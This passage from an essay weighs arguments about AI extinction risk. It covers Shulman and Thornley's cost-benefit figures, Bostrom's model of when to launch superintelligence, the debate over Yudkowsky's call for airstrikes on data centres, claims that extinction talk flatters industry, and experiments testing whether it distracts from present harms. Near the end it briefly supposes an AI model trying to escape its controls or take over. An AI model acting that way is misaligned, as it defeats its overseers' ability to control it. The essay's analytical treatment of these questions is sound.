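Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reached a similar conclusion about public spending in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They applied the cost-benefit analysis that the US government already uses for road safety and pollution. At $10 million for each death prevented, lowering the chance that all 340 million Americans die by a tenth of a percentage point is worth

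340,000,000 × 0.001 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion,

or roughly a tenth of a year's national output. Shulman and Thornley concluded that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes than they do, even if they count only their present citizens. They also argued that longtermists should rely on this standard in democratic politics. A government that followed longtermism strictly could demand sacrifices for future generations that its citizens would never accept.

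The charge about principle doesn't apply to the many people who worry about AI but are not longtermists. Hinton and Bengio came to the subject through mainstream computer science, and Brennan describes effective altruists who accept the arguments about AI but reject the ethics of very large populations.

Concern for living people can also be a reason to build superintelligence despite the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom asked when people now alive should want superintelligence if they considered only their own lives. He compared building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive will eventually die anyway. If a successful superintelligence permanently gave everyone the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average instead of about 40. On that assumption, if the only choice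 were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 97%.

The real choice includes waiting while safety improves. In a simplified version of the problem, let m be the share of living people who die each year, about 0.0075, and p the current chance that a launch kills everyone. Let σ be the rate at which safety work lowers p. Waiting a little longer reduces the risk by σp but costs the people who die in the meantime their share of a good outcome, so it is worthwhile only while

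σp > m(1 − p), or equivalently p > m/(m + σ).

The table starts from a 20% chance of catastrophe and assumes that success would end nearly all deaths.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | 43% (already below it) | None |
| 10% | 6.6% | About 10 years |
| 50% | 1.1% | About 4 years |
| 90% | 0.3% | Under 2 years |

Living people should therefore wait longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. Waiting gains little if safety hardly improves, and a short wait is enough if it improves quickly. Bostrom's fuller models also accounted for people's quality of life and for valuing near years above distant ones. Under many settings, the best course was to move quickly to the point where AGI is possible, then pause briefly before full deployment. He warned that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

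The length of the wait depends heavily on how many deaths superintelligence could prevent. If it prevented only a tenth of them, the ten-year wait in the table would become about 30 years. The best launch date also differs among people alive today. If the risk fell by 10% a year, an 80-year-old would do best with an immediate launch, while a healthy 20-year-old would do better to wait about two decades. Nobody has asked the world's 8 billion people whether they accept these odds, as a surgeon would ask a patient.

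Bostrom's paper reverses the usual charge by arguing that someone who gives full weight to future generations will accept a very long delay, while someone who cares only about people alive today may want to go faster. On the timing of AI, then, longtermists do ask people alive today to make a sacrifice, which is to wait longer. Defenders who appeal to the interests of people alive today need to show that a pause would reduce the risk quickly enough to justify the deaths in the meantime that AI might have prevented, and a high p(doom) alone doesn't establish that.

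### Whether the stakes excuse harm

Critics who charge that the argument can justify extreme action mainly cite Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time*. He called for an international agreement to shut down large AI training runs, and for states to be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to state that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* (2023) described this as explicitly advocating violent solutions. Torres asks what people would rule out when protecting an astronomically valuable future.

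The article proposed that states act to enforce an agreement. It said that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange, but it did not call for one. An addition to the LessWrong version rejected violence by individuals. The article also did not rest its case on distant generations. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* quotes its central prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die", and Yudkowsky wrote about the grief of parents who expected their daughter not to grow up. Soares gave The Spectator the same justification for bombing data centres as a last resort, even in a nuclear-armed rogue state: "You have to, because otherwise you die".

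Another of Yudkowsky's statements fits Torres's reading better. According to Truthdig, when asked how many people could die to prevent AGI, he replied that enough survivors should remain to form a viable population, because there would then still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". He was answering a question about an upper limit, not proposing a plan, but he did treat the survival of the species and its future in space as what ultimately matters.

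Such conclusions don't depend on concern for future people. Suppose that enforcing a ban added one percentage point to the chance of a nuclear war that would kill 2 billion people. The expected toll would be 20 million deaths. Counting only people alive today, the ban would save as many expected lives if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by a quarter of a percentage point. That reduction looks modest to anyone who puts the chance above 90%.

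Brennan defends the treaty by comparing it to other decisions involving nuclear powers, such as when Western countries accepted some risk of nuclear war by arming Ukraine. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan doesn't see how anyone could enforce it without some threat of force. This is a good reply to the suggestion that only longtermists would take such risks, but it doesn't show that this one would be justified. An airstrike might start a war and fail to stop AI research elsewhere.

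The strongest reason for restraint is that people make mistakes. Brennan says that someone who concludes that an atrocity would prevent extinction is far more likely to have reasoned badly than to be right. Rationalists and effective altruists call refusing to follow an argument to such a conclusion "getting off the crazy train", although Brennan admits that they struggle to give a principled reason for stopping at one point rather than another. Airstrikes under a treaty are much less extreme than an atrocity, but the same doubt applies. The charge about action is therefore serious for writers who are nearly certain and support military force. It is weak against people such as Alexander, who give a lower probability and ask for much milder measures.

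### Whether extinction talk serves the industry

Critics claim that warnings about superintelligence flatter the AI industry and that they distract the public, and the two claims need different evidence. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the first claim in *The AI Con* (2025). Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* quotes their slogan, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster". Bender and Hanna accept that some people who sign statements about extinction are sincere, but think others use the supposed danger to advertise the technology and attract money.

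Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned journalist, criticises technology billionaires' visions of the future in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He also wrote in *The Atlantic* that people who predict destruction by superintelligence serve the same interests as those who expect it to solve every problem. His claim doesn't depend on either group having bad motives. Amazon evidently thought a joke about AI killing someone would help sell its voice assistant. Religion News Service mentions a commercial in which the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines the assistant killing him in various ways.

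Philip Ball makes a related argument in Prospect (2026) that the industry has set the terms of debate. He says reporters treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities because they build AI, while putting critics in a "sceptics box". Bender tells him that society needs many kinds of expertise to counter the companies' power. This is right for questions about AI's effects on work, courts or elections, where a model's developers have no special knowledge. It is less clearly right for the question of whether developers can control a new model, since insiders may have seen evidence that nobody else has.

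The flattery charge has some historical support. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to found OpenAI. Sincere warnings about AGI can therefore help bring it about. But AI companies have often fought laws based on the same warnings. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

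People in the industry also make the opposite argument. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, warns with Richards and Lajoie in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that a focus on extinction may keep society from dealing with AI's present dangers. Nick Clegg made much the same argument while he was a senior executive at Meta. If a convenient conclusion were enough to discredit an argument, the critics' argument would be discredited too, so both sides' claims need to be checked on their merits.

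### Testing the distraction claim

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, says in Ball's essay that if we regulate a fantasy, "we lose sight of where the real power lies". *Big bang, low bar* (2023), a reply to the editorial, says that the larger the potential damage, the less likely it needs to be before we take it seriously. People insure their houses on this principle, though most houses never burn down. The principle is sound, but it doesn't determine how a government should divide its time between a possible catastrophe and a harm that is already happening.

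In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on individuals. In three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024, they assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to one of four groups. One group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits, each in five headlines with short introductions, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how serious each would be.

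Reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. In the first study, it also raised their rating of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, though the third study found only weak evidence of such a rise. Concern about immediate harms should have fallen if it had simply moved to extinction. People in every group of the third study thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than extinction, and more likely to do so.

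In the second study, however, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the studies, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11, and its reported figures imply a likely range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A fall of 0.42 is therefore unlikely to be typical, although a small one remains possible.

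The experiments measured the effect of a single short exposure on paid online participants, who were balanced by gender and ideology but not otherwise representative. Years of news coverage could have a different effect. A person can also raise two ratings at once, whereas a parliament that spends a day on one bill can't spend that day on another. The University of Zurich quotes Emma Hoes saying only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" take attention away from present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, went further, saying the distraction claim "simply is not true". The study supports Hoes's more cautious wording. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) correctly notes that the study leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

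Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined some of those institutional effects in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. The researchers divided the distraction argument into four claims: that extinction talk increases investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies direct discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for hypothetical systems. For each, they asked whether the effect exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it distracts from present harms. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extinction.

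Their evidence on legislation is also fairly strong for the period it covers. In 2024, Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, although President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Later events in California are consistent with this evidence. In autumn 2025, Newsom signed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks, and two weeks later he signed one on companion chatbots. Funding to address present harms has grown too. Ten American foundations promised over $200 million for AI in the public interest in 2023, and a partly overlapping group promised $500 million over five years in 2025.

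None of this shows what legislators and donors would have done if nobody had talked about extinction, and at least one institution has clearly narrowed its agenda. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This example only partly supports the critics, because the new name reflected concern about crime and national security more than about a machine takeover. But it does show that an institution can drop a present harm when it concentrates on the most severe ones.

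A powerful group can decide which harms count even if it doesn't crowd out other work. ITWeb points out that companies can influence regulation without writing the rules, by shaping which risks get attention and whose expertise counts. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that debates in rich countries overlook the global South whether they focus on extinction or on immediate harms. It cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate large language models. More attention to present harms in those debates would not necessarily help people in Kenya.

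Some policies serve both agendas. Independent audits and rules for reporting incidents can reveal a biased hiring system as well as a model that tries to escape its controls. Other policies compete, as Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge. Removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent a takeover, and a regulator with twenty specialists has to decide what they work on. Researchers could find out how often such choices go against work on present harms by comparing hearings, budgets and news coverage before and after a sudden increase in alarm, such as the one Coxon's resignation produced in September 2026.
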